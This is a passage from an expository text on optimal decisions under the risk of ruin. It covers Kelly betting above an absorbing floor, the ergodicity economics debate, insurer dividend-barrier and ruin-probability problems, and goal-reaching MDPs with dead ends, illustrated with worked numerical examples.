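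The preference for the risky action near failure also depends on discounting. Without discounting, a bettor whose funds are declining would eventually pay the same full penalty under any policy, so delaying it would gain nothing. The safe action would then be better near failure, because it would end the game at a cost of 16, while the risky action would have a 60% chance of ending it at a cost of 50.

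The names in Chen's title come from psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. In their account, people are cautious about gains, gamble to avoid losses, and weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. That figure is close to 2.23, but λ can take many other values, and Chen says that it should not be read as an estimate of the psychological quantity. Chen also does not claim to explain human behaviour or to show that people's aversion to losses is optimal. The model leaves out how people distort probabilities and respond to wording. In the model, a failure state is enough to produce patterns like those in prospect theory, but other causes could produce them too.

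### Staking a fraction of wealth

Chen's bettor wins and loses fixed amounts, but investors usually stake a share of their wealth, so their gains and losses scale with it. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how large the share should be. Kelly's gambler receives tips about baseball results over an unreliable private wire and can still bet at even money. Each tip is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p.

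A gambler who stakes a fraction f of current wealth every time multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss. After many bets, the shares of wins and losses settle at p and q, so the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) to zero gives the Kelly fraction, f = p − q. If a tip is right 60% of the time, the gambler should stake 20% of current wealth.

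| Fraction staked, p = 0.6 | Average wealth after 100 bets | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (half Kelly) | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 (Kelly) | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 (double Kelly) | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 83 million | 0 |

A gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything on each of 100 bets has the highest average final wealth, but only because of the outcome in which all 100 bets win, which has a probability of less than one in 10²². At double the Kelly fraction, the median gambler loses money even though the game is favourable. Betting half the Kelly fraction keeps about three quarters of the growth rate with much smaller swings. *Optimal Betting* (2025) calls any positive stake below the full Kelly fraction "fractional Kelly".

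Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. His choice did not depend on how much the gambler values money. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest his winnings, the winnings themselves would add up, and he should maximise their expected value instead.

A Kelly gambler never reaches zero if money is infinitely divisible, because each loss removes only a fraction of wealth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, adds the condition that the gambler must not borrow. But in practice, gamblers usually go bankrupt at some level of wealth above zero, such as the smallest stake a casino accepts or the point at which a lender closes the account.

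For small, frequent bets, the chance of ever falling to such a floor has a simple form. Let μ be the mean return per unit staked and σ² its variance. A gambler who stakes f has log wealth with drift m = fμ − f²σ²/2 and variance f²σ² per bet. The continuous version of the gambler's ruin formula gives a probability of exp(−2md/(f²σ²)) of ever falling by d. The Kelly fraction is now μ/σ². If f is k times that fraction, starting wealth is W and the floor is L, the probability is

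(L/W)^(2/k − 1).

A gambler who bets full Kelly with wealth W has probability L/W of ever falling to the floor L. If W is twice L, that chance is one in two, however favourable the game. Betting half Kelly reduces it to one in eight.

Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. In 1,000 runs from a starting wealth of 1,000, the median full Kelly bettor finished with about 17,300, and one finished with 18. Half Kelly had a median of about 8,000 and a minimum of 145. By the formula, nearly half of the full Kelly runs should have touched 500 along the way, but only 84 ended at or below it. An absorbing floor at 500 would have ended the others before they could recover.

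### The best stake above a floor

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, ask what fraction of wealth a bettor should stake to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth when the floor is absorbing. The bettor chooses one fraction in advance and keeps it. If wealth reaches the floor L, play stops and the bettor is left with a residual value S below L.

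They prove that when bets are small and frequent, the best fraction is strictly below Kelly whenever wealth could reach the floor before the horizon. The floor reduces the expected logarithm by

cP + mR,

where c = log(L/S) is the size of the final drop, P is the chance of hitting the floor, m is the growth rate and R is the expected time lost by stopping early. Both P and R increase with the stake. At the Kelly fraction the growth rate is at its peak, so a slightly smaller stake costs almost no growth but reduces the loss from hitting the floor.

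Over a very long horizon, the bettor should maximise the growth rate multiplied by the chance of never touching the floor. The residual value no longer matters, because the drop happens only once while growth accumulates. Solving that problem gives the following stakes.

| Wealth as a multiple of the floor | Best stake as a share of Kelly | Chance of ever hitting the floor at that stake | Same chance at full Kelly | Apparent risk aversion |
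|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 27% | 55% | 91% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 78% | 8% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 1.2 |

The last column gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion, η, that an economist would infer from the stake without knowing about the floor. The coefficient is 1 for a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm and higher for a more cautious one. With no floor, a bettor in this setting stakes 1/η of the Kelly fraction. All four bettors in the table have the same objective, but the one closest to the floor seems about three times as risk-averse as the one farthest away.

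In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the best stake falls as the horizon lengthens to a few hundred bets, because the bettor has more time to hit the floor. It then rises as the loss from the final drop becomes small compared with the potential growth. If the drop is shallow enough, the stake instead approaches its long-run level from above. The switch between these patterns occurs where the floor equals the geometric mean of the residual value and the starting wealth. With a floor of 100 and a residual value of 10, that is a starting wealth of 1,000.

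A floor can also encourage excessive risk. Suppose the floor is 100, the residual value is 90, and a bettor with 105 stakes about 22% of it. A loss would leave about 82, but the bettor receives 90 because play stops. Someone else in effect covers part of the loss, as creditors do for a company with limited liability. Zhang and colleagues find that the best stake exceeds the Kelly fraction in a narrow range of such cases. The effect requires bets large enough to take wealth below the floor, and it disappears when wealth changes continuously.

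These results apply to a bettor who can't adjust the fraction. A bettor who can might apply the Kelly fraction only to the money above the floor. Each round then multiplies that surplus by 1 + f or 1 − f, so it never reaches zero. Wealth therefore stays above the floor and still grows at the Kelly rate in the long run, but while the surplus is small, the stake is much smaller and growth is slower. An insurer that invests part of its reserve to lower its chance of ruin also has to decide how its exposure should change with the size of the reserve.

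### Growth rate or expected utility?

The objective so far has been the logarithm of wealth, a choice economists have debated for decades. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) uses a coin toss that raises wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, median wealth is about half a percent of it, and only 14% of gamblers are ahead.

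*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a version of this game in which the player chooses the stake. The policies PPO learned lost less than staking everything, but they still lost wealth. Staking the Kelly fraction, which is a quarter of wealth here, produces growth of about 0.6% a round, compared with a 5% loss from staking everything.

Peters and Adamou conclude that gamblers should not maximise expected value, because it averages over many imagined gamblers, while a real one lives through a single sequence of bets. They propose maximising the long-run growth rate, which each gambler will almost surely experience if play continues long enough. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when wealth multiplies, and expected wealth when it changes by fixed amounts. A gambler's apparent attitude to risk should therefore depend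 on how wealth evolves.

Economists usually assume that people maximise expected utility, where utility measures how much they value each level of wealth. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (2011, first published in 1971), Samuelson accepts that over a long sequence the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer than a bettor who uses another strategy. The Kelly stake may still not have the highest expected utility, because the rare cases in which it does worse may matter a great deal. For power utility functions other than the logarithm, it is suboptimal at every horizon and never becomes a good approximation to the optimal stake.

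If utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, Samuelson finds that the best policy usually takes more risk than the Kelly strategy at low wealth and less at high wealth. The gambler with a target had a similar reason for bold play, because he gains nothing by going past it. Kelly had already conceded part of this point when he wrote that, if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best policy depends on how the gambler values being broke or having a fortune.

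Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares maximising growth with maximising expected utility for an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with mean return μ and variance σ². The share of wealth in the risky asset that maximises growth is (μ − r)/σ², while the share that maximises expected utility is (μ − r)/(ησ²), where η is the investor's relative risk aversion. The two shares are equal only when η = 1. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) likewise rejects the view that Kelly is the best policy for everyone, regardless of risk tolerance.

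Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, argue that expected utility needs no assumption about averages over time, since it applies equally to a choice made once. They also give an example in which the option with the higher growth rate is clearly worse. Someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of reducing it to practically nothing. That reduction is extreme enough to give B the lower average growth rate, but A always leaves the person with less than a cent, while B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving them with $10 million.

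This shows conclusively that the growth rate is the wrong criterion for three rounds. But the growth argument is about the long run, and over 100,000 rounds B would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding disaster. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would also choose A, so the example counts equally against that approach.

The growth theory predicts that people will choose as if their utility were linear when gambles add to their wealth and logarithmic when gambles multiply it. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants faced both kinds of gamble and chose roughly as predicted. Doctor and colleagues, discussing an early version of the paper, object that the participants' payment depended on ten rounds drawn at random from 312, and that the analysis treated each round as if it paid out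 separately. They add that multiplicative gambles are harder to work out, which could make people more cautious without changing their utility.

Toda complains that the theory doesn't address ordinary problems such as how much to save for retirement while earning and spending. Peters and Adamou extend it in a different direction. For each of a wide class of utility functions, they find a way for wealth to evolve that makes maximising expected utility growth-optimal. This makes the theory more general but also easier to fit to any behaviour, unless someone can observe how wealth evolves without inferring it from people's choices. An experimenter can do that more easily than someone studying investors.

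Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct and treats them as a reason to bet less. When returns are lognormal, half Kelly maximizes expected utility for an investor with η = 2, so the two camps can agree on a stake for different reasons.

A floor makes it harder to tell why a bettor stakes less than the Kelly fraction. A bettor who stakes 60% of it may have η = 1.7 and no floor, or may maximise the expected logarithm with wealth of twice the floor. If the bettor's wealth grew fivefold and they chose a new long-run stake, they would still choose 60% in the first case, but in the second, where wealth would now be ten times the floor, they would choose 85%.

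## A company choosing between dividends and survival

Unlike a bettor trying to stay above a floor, a company can't keep all its gains forever, because its shareholders want to be paid. Every dividend leaves less money to absorb the next loss. Actuaries have studied this conflict closely in insurance, where premiums raise the reserve, claims lower it, and the business ends when the reserve runs out.

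In a simple version, the company's reserve rises by one unit with probability 0.6 each round and otherwise falls by one, and the company closes when the reserve reaches zero. If the company starts with 5 units and never pays a dividend, its shareholders get nothing, but its chance of ever failing is (0.4/0.6)^5, or about 0.13, by the gambler's ruin formula.

Suppose the company instead pays out everything above a fixed level b. The reserve then never exceeds b, so b losses in a row always ruin the company. Any stretch of b rounds is all losses with probability 0.4^b, and the chance of surviving n such stretches is therefore at most (1 − 0.4^b)^n. This bound approaches zero as n grows, so ruin is certain however high b is.

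Each one-unit increase in the level multiplies the company's average life by roughly 1.5. The table uses a starting reserve of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99 per round.

| Company pays out everything above | Expected discounted dividends | Average rounds until ruin | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.9 | 74 | 100% |
| 9 | 15.1 | 476 | 100% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 43,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.6 | 8.3 billion | 100% |
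| Never pays | 0 | – | 13% |

If a round is a quarter of a year, the company that pays out above 9 lasts about 119 years on average. Its ruin is certain only in the very long run, which discounting gives little weight.

### The dividend problem

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2013), in *Risk-Sensitive Dividend Problems*, trace the problem to Bruno de Finetti, who in 1957 asked which dividend policy maximises the expected discounted dividends an insurer pays before ruin. Until then, actuaries had mostly judged an insurer by its probability of ruin, a standard that favours letting the reserve grow without limit.

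A policy that pays out everything above a fixed level is called a barrier policy. In the simple walk, its value V(x) from a reserve of x satisfies

V(x) = 0.99 [0.6 V(x+1) + 0.4 V(x−1)], with V(0) = 0 and V(b+1) = V(b) + 1.

The last condition says that a company one unit above the barrier pays out that unit. The solution is

V(x) = (r₁^x − r₂^x) / [r₁^b (r₁ − 1) + r₂^b (1 − r₂)],

where r₁ = 1.046 and r₂ = 0.637 are the roots of 0.594r² − r + 0.396 = 0. The barrier b appears only in the denominator, so the b that makes the denominator smallest is best whatever the starting reserve. Here it is 9.

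A barrier beats more complicated rules because each unit of money added to the reserve is worth less than the one before, while a unit paid as a dividend is worth 1. A unit in the reserve is worth V(x) − V(x−1), the amount by which it raises the value of the company. The first is worth 5.4, because the company fails without it, but the ninth is worth only 1.006. A tenth would be worth less than 1, so the company should pay it out. In their 1959 study of what they called games of economic survival, Martin Shubik and Gerald Thompson showed that a barrier policy is optimal in a similar model.

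The argument assumes that each unit of reserve is worth less than the one before, which may not hold when claims are large. Suppose a company earns 1 with probability 0.9 each round and loses 7 otherwise, and is ruined if its reserve falls below zero. With the same discount factor, a company with 6 units should pay out all 6 (worth 14.2, against 13.9 for saving until it has 7), because a single loss would ruin it anyway. A company with 7 can survive one loss and should keep all 7 (worth 15.6, against 15.2 for paying them out). The best policy is to pay out everything when the reserve is below 7, and otherwise to keep 7 and pay out the rest.

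Rules like this, which alternate between ranges where the company pays dividends and ranges where it saves, are called band policies. A barrier policy is a band policy with one range of each kind. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that a band policy is optimal for a general discrete-time insurer.

### Do profit-maximising firms disappear?

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion from the argument that the market eliminates firms that don't maximise profit. Economists often use that argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, and Milton Friedman gave its best-known version in 1953.

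Their firm has random earnings that vary continuously around a positive mean, and it fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as expected discounted payments to the owners, because a firm that maximised discounted earnings would never pay the owners. The best policy is again a barrier, so a profit-maximising firm is certain to fail and has a finite expected lifetime.

This remains true if the firm can choose how risky its business is, as long as returns diminish as capital grows and no project is riskless. When its capital is near zero, the firm chooses the project with the highest ratio of mean to variance, the same choice a firm interested only in survival would make. At the barrier, it chooses the project with the highest mean, regardless of variance. Choosing cautiously near zero delays failure but can't prevent it, because the barrier still limits the firm's capital.

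Many less profitable policies have a positive chance of lasting for ever. If earnings have mean m and variance s per unit of time, and a firm with capital y pays out at a constant rate w below m, the continuous version of the gambler's ruin formula gives it a survival probability of

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s).

With numbers like those of the simple walk (m = 0.2, s = 0.96, y = 5), a firm that pays out half its mean earnings has a 65% chance of surviving for ever, but its owners receive only about half the discounted value they would get under the best barrier policy.

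They don't have to give up nearly that much. Dutta and Radner describe a firm that copies the profit-maximising policy but keeps part of each dividend as an extra reserve. When the profit-maximising firm would fail, the copying firm still has this reserve and can continue. The next table applies the idea to the simple walk with a barrier of 9. To keep the calculation short, the copying firm pays no dividends after the profit-maximising firm would have failed.

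| Share of each dividend kept | Expected discounted dividends | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 41% |
| 5% | 14.4 | 67% |
| 20% | 12.1 | 81% |

A small sacrifice makes a large difference because the barrier firm pays 100 units in dividends on average before it fails. Five per cent of that is about 5 units, as much as the firm started with.

A firm that doesn't maximise profit can still raise money in Dutta and Radner's model, because investors care only about their return and fund any firm that offers the market rate. Suppose a firm needs 10 from investors, who require payments worth 12 in return, and could generate 15 if it maximised profit. The entrepreneur can take the remaining 3 or leave some of it in the firm as protection against failure. Only a firm that can barely offer the market rate has to maximise profit. Other firms can pursue different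 goals if the most productive opportunities are scarce, or if they have no unrecoverable start-up costs.

If new firms of both kinds keep entering, the profit maximisers fail about as fast as they enter, while the firms that will never fail accumulate. The share of profit maximisers among surviving firms therefore approaches zero, though this can take a long time. If ten profit maximisers start each year and last 50 years on average, about 500 are operating at any time. If one firm that will never fail enters each year, it takes 500 years for such firms to match that number.

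The result also concerns the number of surviving firms, not their wealth. Dutta and Radner cite a related model of product competition by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive dominate the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. The owners of a failed profit maximiser did not make a mistake either, since their expected payout was higher than it would have been from a firm that saved more.

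### Objections to the result

Shareholders can rescue a good firm that has had bad luck, but Dutta and Radner argue that they will let it close if raising new money is expensive. If new money is cheap, the firm can survive, but only through repeated rescues, and it will eventually close if each rescue costs enough more than the last.

Competitors might also copy the best technology. If they can copy it instantly and without limit, no investor will fund a firm that doesn't maximise profit, and Friedman's argument holds. Dutta and Radner show that any delay in copying restores their result, though a short delay leaves entrepreneurs little to save.

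Takeovers are a more serious problem for the theory. A firm with a lot of cash attracts buyers who would pay the cash out. Dutta and Radner accept that this threat could limit how much a firm saves, and leave the question for later work. If buyers could always force a firm back to its barrier cheaply, the model would have no immortal firms.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, argue that investors with correct expectations would never fund a non-maximising firm if markets were complete (if people could trade claims on every possible outcome). Dutta and Radner's investors also have correct expectations, but they have no reason to object if they get the market return, because the money left in the firm would otherwise have gone to the entrepreneur. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can pay for a firm's survival out of their own share.

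Blume and Easley also describe models in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Selection favours profit maximisers in these models because they grow fastest, although changing prices can still let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can improve its chances of survival relative to its profit-maximising rivals by giving up some profit, if this hurts them even more.

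People seem willing to give up profit to survive. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) asked participants to withdraw earnings from a randomly changing cash reserve. They moved decisively towards the most profitable policy when it also had a high survival rate, but when profit and survival conflicted sharply, they kept too much cash throughout to maximize profit.

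Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the participants' caution. In the *Supplement to "Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment"*, Oprea shows that their total earnings varied more under the policies they used than they would have under the optimal one, so a participant who disliked uncertain earnings should have withdrawn money sooner.

### Minimising the chance of ruin

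An insurer that cares only about survival pays no dividends, but it still has to decide how much risk to take. The standard model is named after Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér. An insurer with initial reserve x collects premiums at a constant rate c and pays random claims Y₁, Y₂ and so on, so its reserve at time t is

x + ct − (Y₁ + … + Y_N),

where N is the number of claims so far. Claims arrive independently at an average rate λ. If c is above λE[Y], the average cost of claims, the insurer has a positive chance of never failing. Otherwise ruin is certain.

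If claims are not too heavy-tailed, the probability of ruin falls exponentially with the initial reserve x. For some positive number R, e^(−R × reserve) stays constant on average. It starts at e^(−Rx) and is at least 1 when the reserve falls below zero, so the probability of ruin can't exceed e^(−Rx). With a premium rate of c = 1, a claim arrival rate of λ = 2 and exponentially distributed claims averaging 1/3, R is 1. The exact probability of ruin is (2/3)e^(−x), or about 25% from a reserve of 1.

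Reinsurance lowers the risk by passing part of each claim to another insurer, at a price. When many small claims make the reserve move almost continuously, the survival formula above (with w = 0) shows that the insurer should maximise m/s, the ratio of mean income to variance. Suppose keeping all its business gives m = 0.2 and s = 0.96, while passing on everything would lose 0.1 per round. Keeping a share π gives a mean of 0.3π − 0.1 and a variance of 0.96π². The ratio is highest at π = 2/3. With a reserve of 5, keeping this share instead of all the business lowers the chance of ruin from 12.5% to 9.6% but halves the mean income.

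An insurer can also invest in shares. Since they are risky, one might expect an insurer trying to avoid ruin to stay away from them, or at least to hold fewer when its reserve is low. Sid Browne showed in 1995 that, if cash earns no interest, the insurer should hold a constant amount in shares whatever its reserve. Let the shares have mean return μ and variance σ² per unit invested, independent of the claims. Investing an amount f changes the ratio to

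(m + fμ) / (s + f²σ²).

The reserve doesn't appear in this expression, so neither does it affect the best f, which is

f = √((m/μ)² + s/σ²) − m/μ.

With μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the insurer should hold 2.3 units of shares. This lowers its chance of ruin from a reserve of 5 from 12.5% to 6.8%, because the extra income outweighs the extra variance. The same holding is optimal with a reserve of 100 or of 1, though an insurer with a reserve of 1 must borrow to buy it. A Kelly bettor would instead stake a constant fraction of wealth.

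The answer changes when someone can reach complete safety. Bayraktar and Cohen (2018), in *Risk Sensitive Control of the Lifetime Ruin Problem*, consider a person who lives off savings and wants the money to last until they die. If the interest covers their spending, they should hold no shares. If it doesn't, the best holding in their model is proportional to the annual shortfall, so it shrinks as wealth grows and interest covers more of the spending. For a person with a 4% annual risk of death, and shares with 20% volatility that return 4 percentage points more than cash, the best holding is about 17 times the shortfall.

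Bayraktar and Cohen also add a penalty for living close to ruin. The penalty leads the person to hold more shares, not fewer, because escaping from low wealth becomes more valuable.

Later work also drops the assumption that the chance of a claim is constant. Tian and Bai (2020), in *Minimizing the Ruin Probability under the Sparre Andersen Model*, let it depend on the time since the last claim, which the insurer must track along with its reserve. The insurer buys reinsurance to minimize its chance of ruin before a fixed date. If passing on all claims costs 0.2 units a month more than the premiums bring in, an insurer with more than 2.4 units can guarantee its survival for a year by doing so, and the problem is only difficult for an insurer with less.

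### When one claim brings more

Disasters and cyberattacks often produce many claims in a short time. *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath, 2026) studies the dividend problem with such claims. Each claim raises the rate of further claims by 0.4, and the rate then falls back towards a normal level of 2. Premiums and average claim size are the same as in the example with c = 1. The owners can also put in new money, but each unit counts as a cost of 1.8.

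Aubert and colleagues simulated 100,000 histories up to time 100 from several starting points, with and without the policy that maximises discounted dividends minus the cost of new money.

| Starting reserve and claim rate | Ruined, no dividends or new money | Ruined, best policy | Median time of ruin, no dividends or new money | Median time of ruin, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 100% | 0.5 | 4.8 |
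| 1 and 2 | 52.4% | 100% | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 61.0% | 100% | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The medians include only companies that fail. Without dividends, those companies fail early, before the reserve has had time to grow. Under the best policy, the reserve never grows large, so every company eventually fails.

Companies that pay no dividends fail so often mainly because the self-exciting process produces more claims, averaging 2.5 per unit of time in the long run, and less because the claims cluster. If independent claims arrived at that constant rate, 83% of companies starting with nothing and 51% of those starting with 1 would fail, close to the simulated figures.

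New money helps companies survive early setbacks. Aubert and colleagues prove that owners should contribute only when the reserve has fallen below zero, and then only enough to bring it back to zero. The rescue is worthwhile if 1.8 times the deficit is less than the value of the rescued company. At a claim rate of 3, a company with no reserve is worth 0.68, so the owners should cover deficits up to 0.38. At a rate of 4, the limit is 0.29. Because claims are exponential, deficits average 1/3, so owners following this policy would rescue about 68% of companies that fall into deficit at the lower rate and 59% at the higher rate.

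At very high claim rates, the owners should pay out the whole reserve before claims consume it. For some parameters, there is also a band of reserve levels in which the company should keep its reserve and wait for claims to subside. Below the band it should pay everything out, and above the band it should pay dividends.

### Dividends with a limit on ruin

A regulator, or an owner who values the company for its own sake, may want both dividends and a reasonable chance of survival. One approach is to add a penalty for ruin to the dividend problem. In the simple walk, a penalty of 100 raises the best barrier from 9 to 14. Discounted dividends fall from 15.1 to 13.0, and the company's average life rises from 476 rounds to about 3,800. But ruin is still certain under any finite penalty, because the discounted penalty for a late enough ruin is too small to justify holding back more dividends.

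The company can also maximise dividends subject to a limit on the probability of ruin. Over a fixed number of rounds, a high enough barrier may meet the limit. If the limit applies for ever, no fixed barrier can meet it, so the company must keep raising the barrier as it ages, though it can do so slowly. Raising the barrier by one unit multiplies the hazard by about 2/3. If the company raises it by one unit each time its age grows by 40%, the hazards have a finite sum and the company has a positive chance of lasting for ever. If it waits until its age has grown by 50%, the longer wait cancels the lower hazard and ruin is again certain.

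Dutta and Radner pose the reverse problem of maximising the chance of survival while still paying investors the market return, but say they don't know the solution. The example of the firm that keeps 5% of each dividend shows that good compromises exist, but not which one is best.

Making the company risk-averse does not replace a limit on ruin. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz maximise the expected utility of discounted dividends and find that, with exponential utility, the best policy is a band policy whose bands change over time. This objective penalises uncertainty about what shareholders receive, and they can remove that uncertainty by taking the money now. At the extreme, an owner who considers only the worst outcome pays out the entire reserve at once, since the company could lose anything it keeps.

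## A controller that must reach a goal and avoid forbidden states

Unlike a company that limits its chance of ruin, a delivery vehicle has a destination to reach. Its trip ends in success if it arrives, and in failure if it enters a region it can't leave, such as a ditch or deep water.

Planners usually model a trip like this as a stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which every action has a cost and the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. A state from which no policy can reach the goal is a dead end. Suppose the vehicle can take a short route that lasts 10 minutes and ends in a ditch 1% of the time, or a long one that lasts 30 minutes and ends in a ditch 0.1% of the time. If each minute before arrival adds 1 to the cost, a vehicle stuck in a ditch accumulates cost for ever. Both routes then have infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank them. *A Theory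 of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) points out that the standard model avoids this problem only by assuming that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state.

Counting time only up to the crash is no better, because a vehicle that drives into a ditch after one minute then has a very low cost. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example in which one policy reaches the goal 95% of the time at an expected cost of 1.1. Another policy collects a small reward at the start and reaches the goal only 5% of the time. Its expected cost is −0.9, so it ranks higher under the usual criterion.

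The standard repairs change the objective, and they lead to different choices between the two routes.

| Objective | Choice | Chance of failure | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for failure below 2,222 minutes | Short route | 1% | 10 minutes |
| Penalty for failure above 2,222 minutes | Long route | 0.1% | 30 minutes |
| Lowest time with failure capped at 0.5% | Short route with probability 0.44 | 0.5% | 21.1 minutes |
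| Highest chance of success, then lowest time | Long route | 0.1% | 30 minutes |
| Highest chance of arriving before failing | Long route | 0.1% | 30 minutes |

### A price on failure

If failing adds a penalty of D minutes and the vehicle spends the full travel time whether or not it arrives, the average total, including the penalty, is 10 + 0.01D minutes for the short route and 30 + 0.001D for the long one. The long route takes 20 more minutes and lowers the chance of failure by 0.009, so it is better if D is above 20/0.009, or about 2,222 minutes.

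A finite penalty makes sense when the loss from failure is limited. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get there in time, while a cheap flight with a tight connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice.

Charging D only at dead ends has an odd consequence, though. Suppose D is 1,000 and a vehicle is in a state where its only action costs 10.01 and reaches the goal 1% of the time. Its expected cost is 10.01 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,000.01, so a vehicle that still has a chance is worse off than one already in the ditch. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker give up and pay D in any state. The Bellman equation for the expected cost J becomes

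J(s) = min { D, min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ] },

where c is the cost of the action, p gives the odds of the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Giving up works like a guaranteed route to the goal that costs D, so ordinary shortest-path methods apply again. In the example, the vehicle shouldn't set out at all if D is below 10.1 minutes.

A discount factor also makes the expected cost finite, but it implicitly sets a penalty for never arriving. With a factor of γ per minute, a vehicle that never arrives has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ) minutes. If γ is 0.99, this penalty is only 100 minutes, and the short route is better. The long route is better only if γ is above about 0.99955, where the penalty exceeds about 2,210 minutes. Teichteil-Königsbuch likewise warns that discounting can favour policies that don't have the best chance of reaching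 the goal.

### Success first, cost second

For some failures, no penalty seems large enough. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbers planning an ascent of Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. They propose choosing the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal and, among those, the one with the lowest expected cost on the trips that succeed. Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same criterion in the same year. This ordering is called lexicographic because the second criterion only breaks ties in the first, as the second letter of a word does in a dictionary.

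The calculation has two stages. The first finds P(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state, and discards every action that would lower it. It also identifies the dead ends, the states from which the goal cannot be reached. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) assigns a cost of −1 to reaching the goal and 0 to everything else, so the dead ends are the states whose lowest expected total cost is zero.

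The second stage considers only successful trips, which changes the odds of each step from p(s′ | s, a) to

p(s′ | s, a) P(s′)/P(s).

Suppose a junction leads with equal probability to two roads, one where success is certain and one where it has probability 0.8. The overall chance of success is 0.9, and 5/9 of the successful trips use the first road. Under the probabilities conditional on success, every trip reaches the goal, so the expected cost is finite and the usual Bellman equation applies.

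The first stage is harder if the vehicle can wait. At a depot where it can either wait or leave on a route with a 0.99 chance of success, the equation is P = max {P, 0.99}, which any P from 0.99 to 1 satisfies. A planner that starts with too high an estimate may never correct it. Kolobov and colleagues' algorithm checks for such loops, but the checks make it slow. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017) later reported solving the problem up to ten times faster in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*.

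Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a threshold above which a penalty gives the same policies as the lexicographic criterion. In their tests on 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and using it was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance, but say that a good value is usually easy to guess. A penalty of 500 would be too low for the vehicle, whose threshold is 2,222.

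The threshold can be enormous when two policies have almost the same chance of success. Suppose a third route takes 300 minutes and fails 0.0999% of the time. It prevents one failure per million trips compared with the 30-minute route, so it is optimal under the lexicographic criterion. A failure penalty would have to exceed 270 million minutes, about 500 years, to justify the same choice. Few people would accept that trade for a delivery vehicle, and even climbers who call their lives priceless might not spend an extra week on the mountain to improve their chance of survival by one in a million.

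The criterion also excludes the cost of failed trips. Teichteil-Königsbuch considers this an advantage, since the cost of a trip that never reaches the goal would otherwise distort the comparison. It is less attractive to a fleet owner who must pay for fuel on failed trips too.

### A cap on the chance of failure

An operator may find it easier to state an acceptable failure rate than a penalty for failure. Minimising expected cost subject to such a limit is a constrained MDP, which Altman covers in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

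Suppose the failure rate is capped at 0.5%. The short route fails 1% of the time, so taking it every time breaks the cap. The long route fails only 0.1% of the time but takes 30 minutes. Choosing the short route with probability x gives a failure rate of 0.01x + 0.001(1 − x), which reaches 0.005 at x = 4/9. The average time is then 21.1 minutes, which neither route alone can achieve within the cap. An ordinary MDP never requires randomisation, because if two actions are equally good, either will do. Under a cap, the best policy may need a failure rate exactly equal to the cap, which only mixing the actions can produce.

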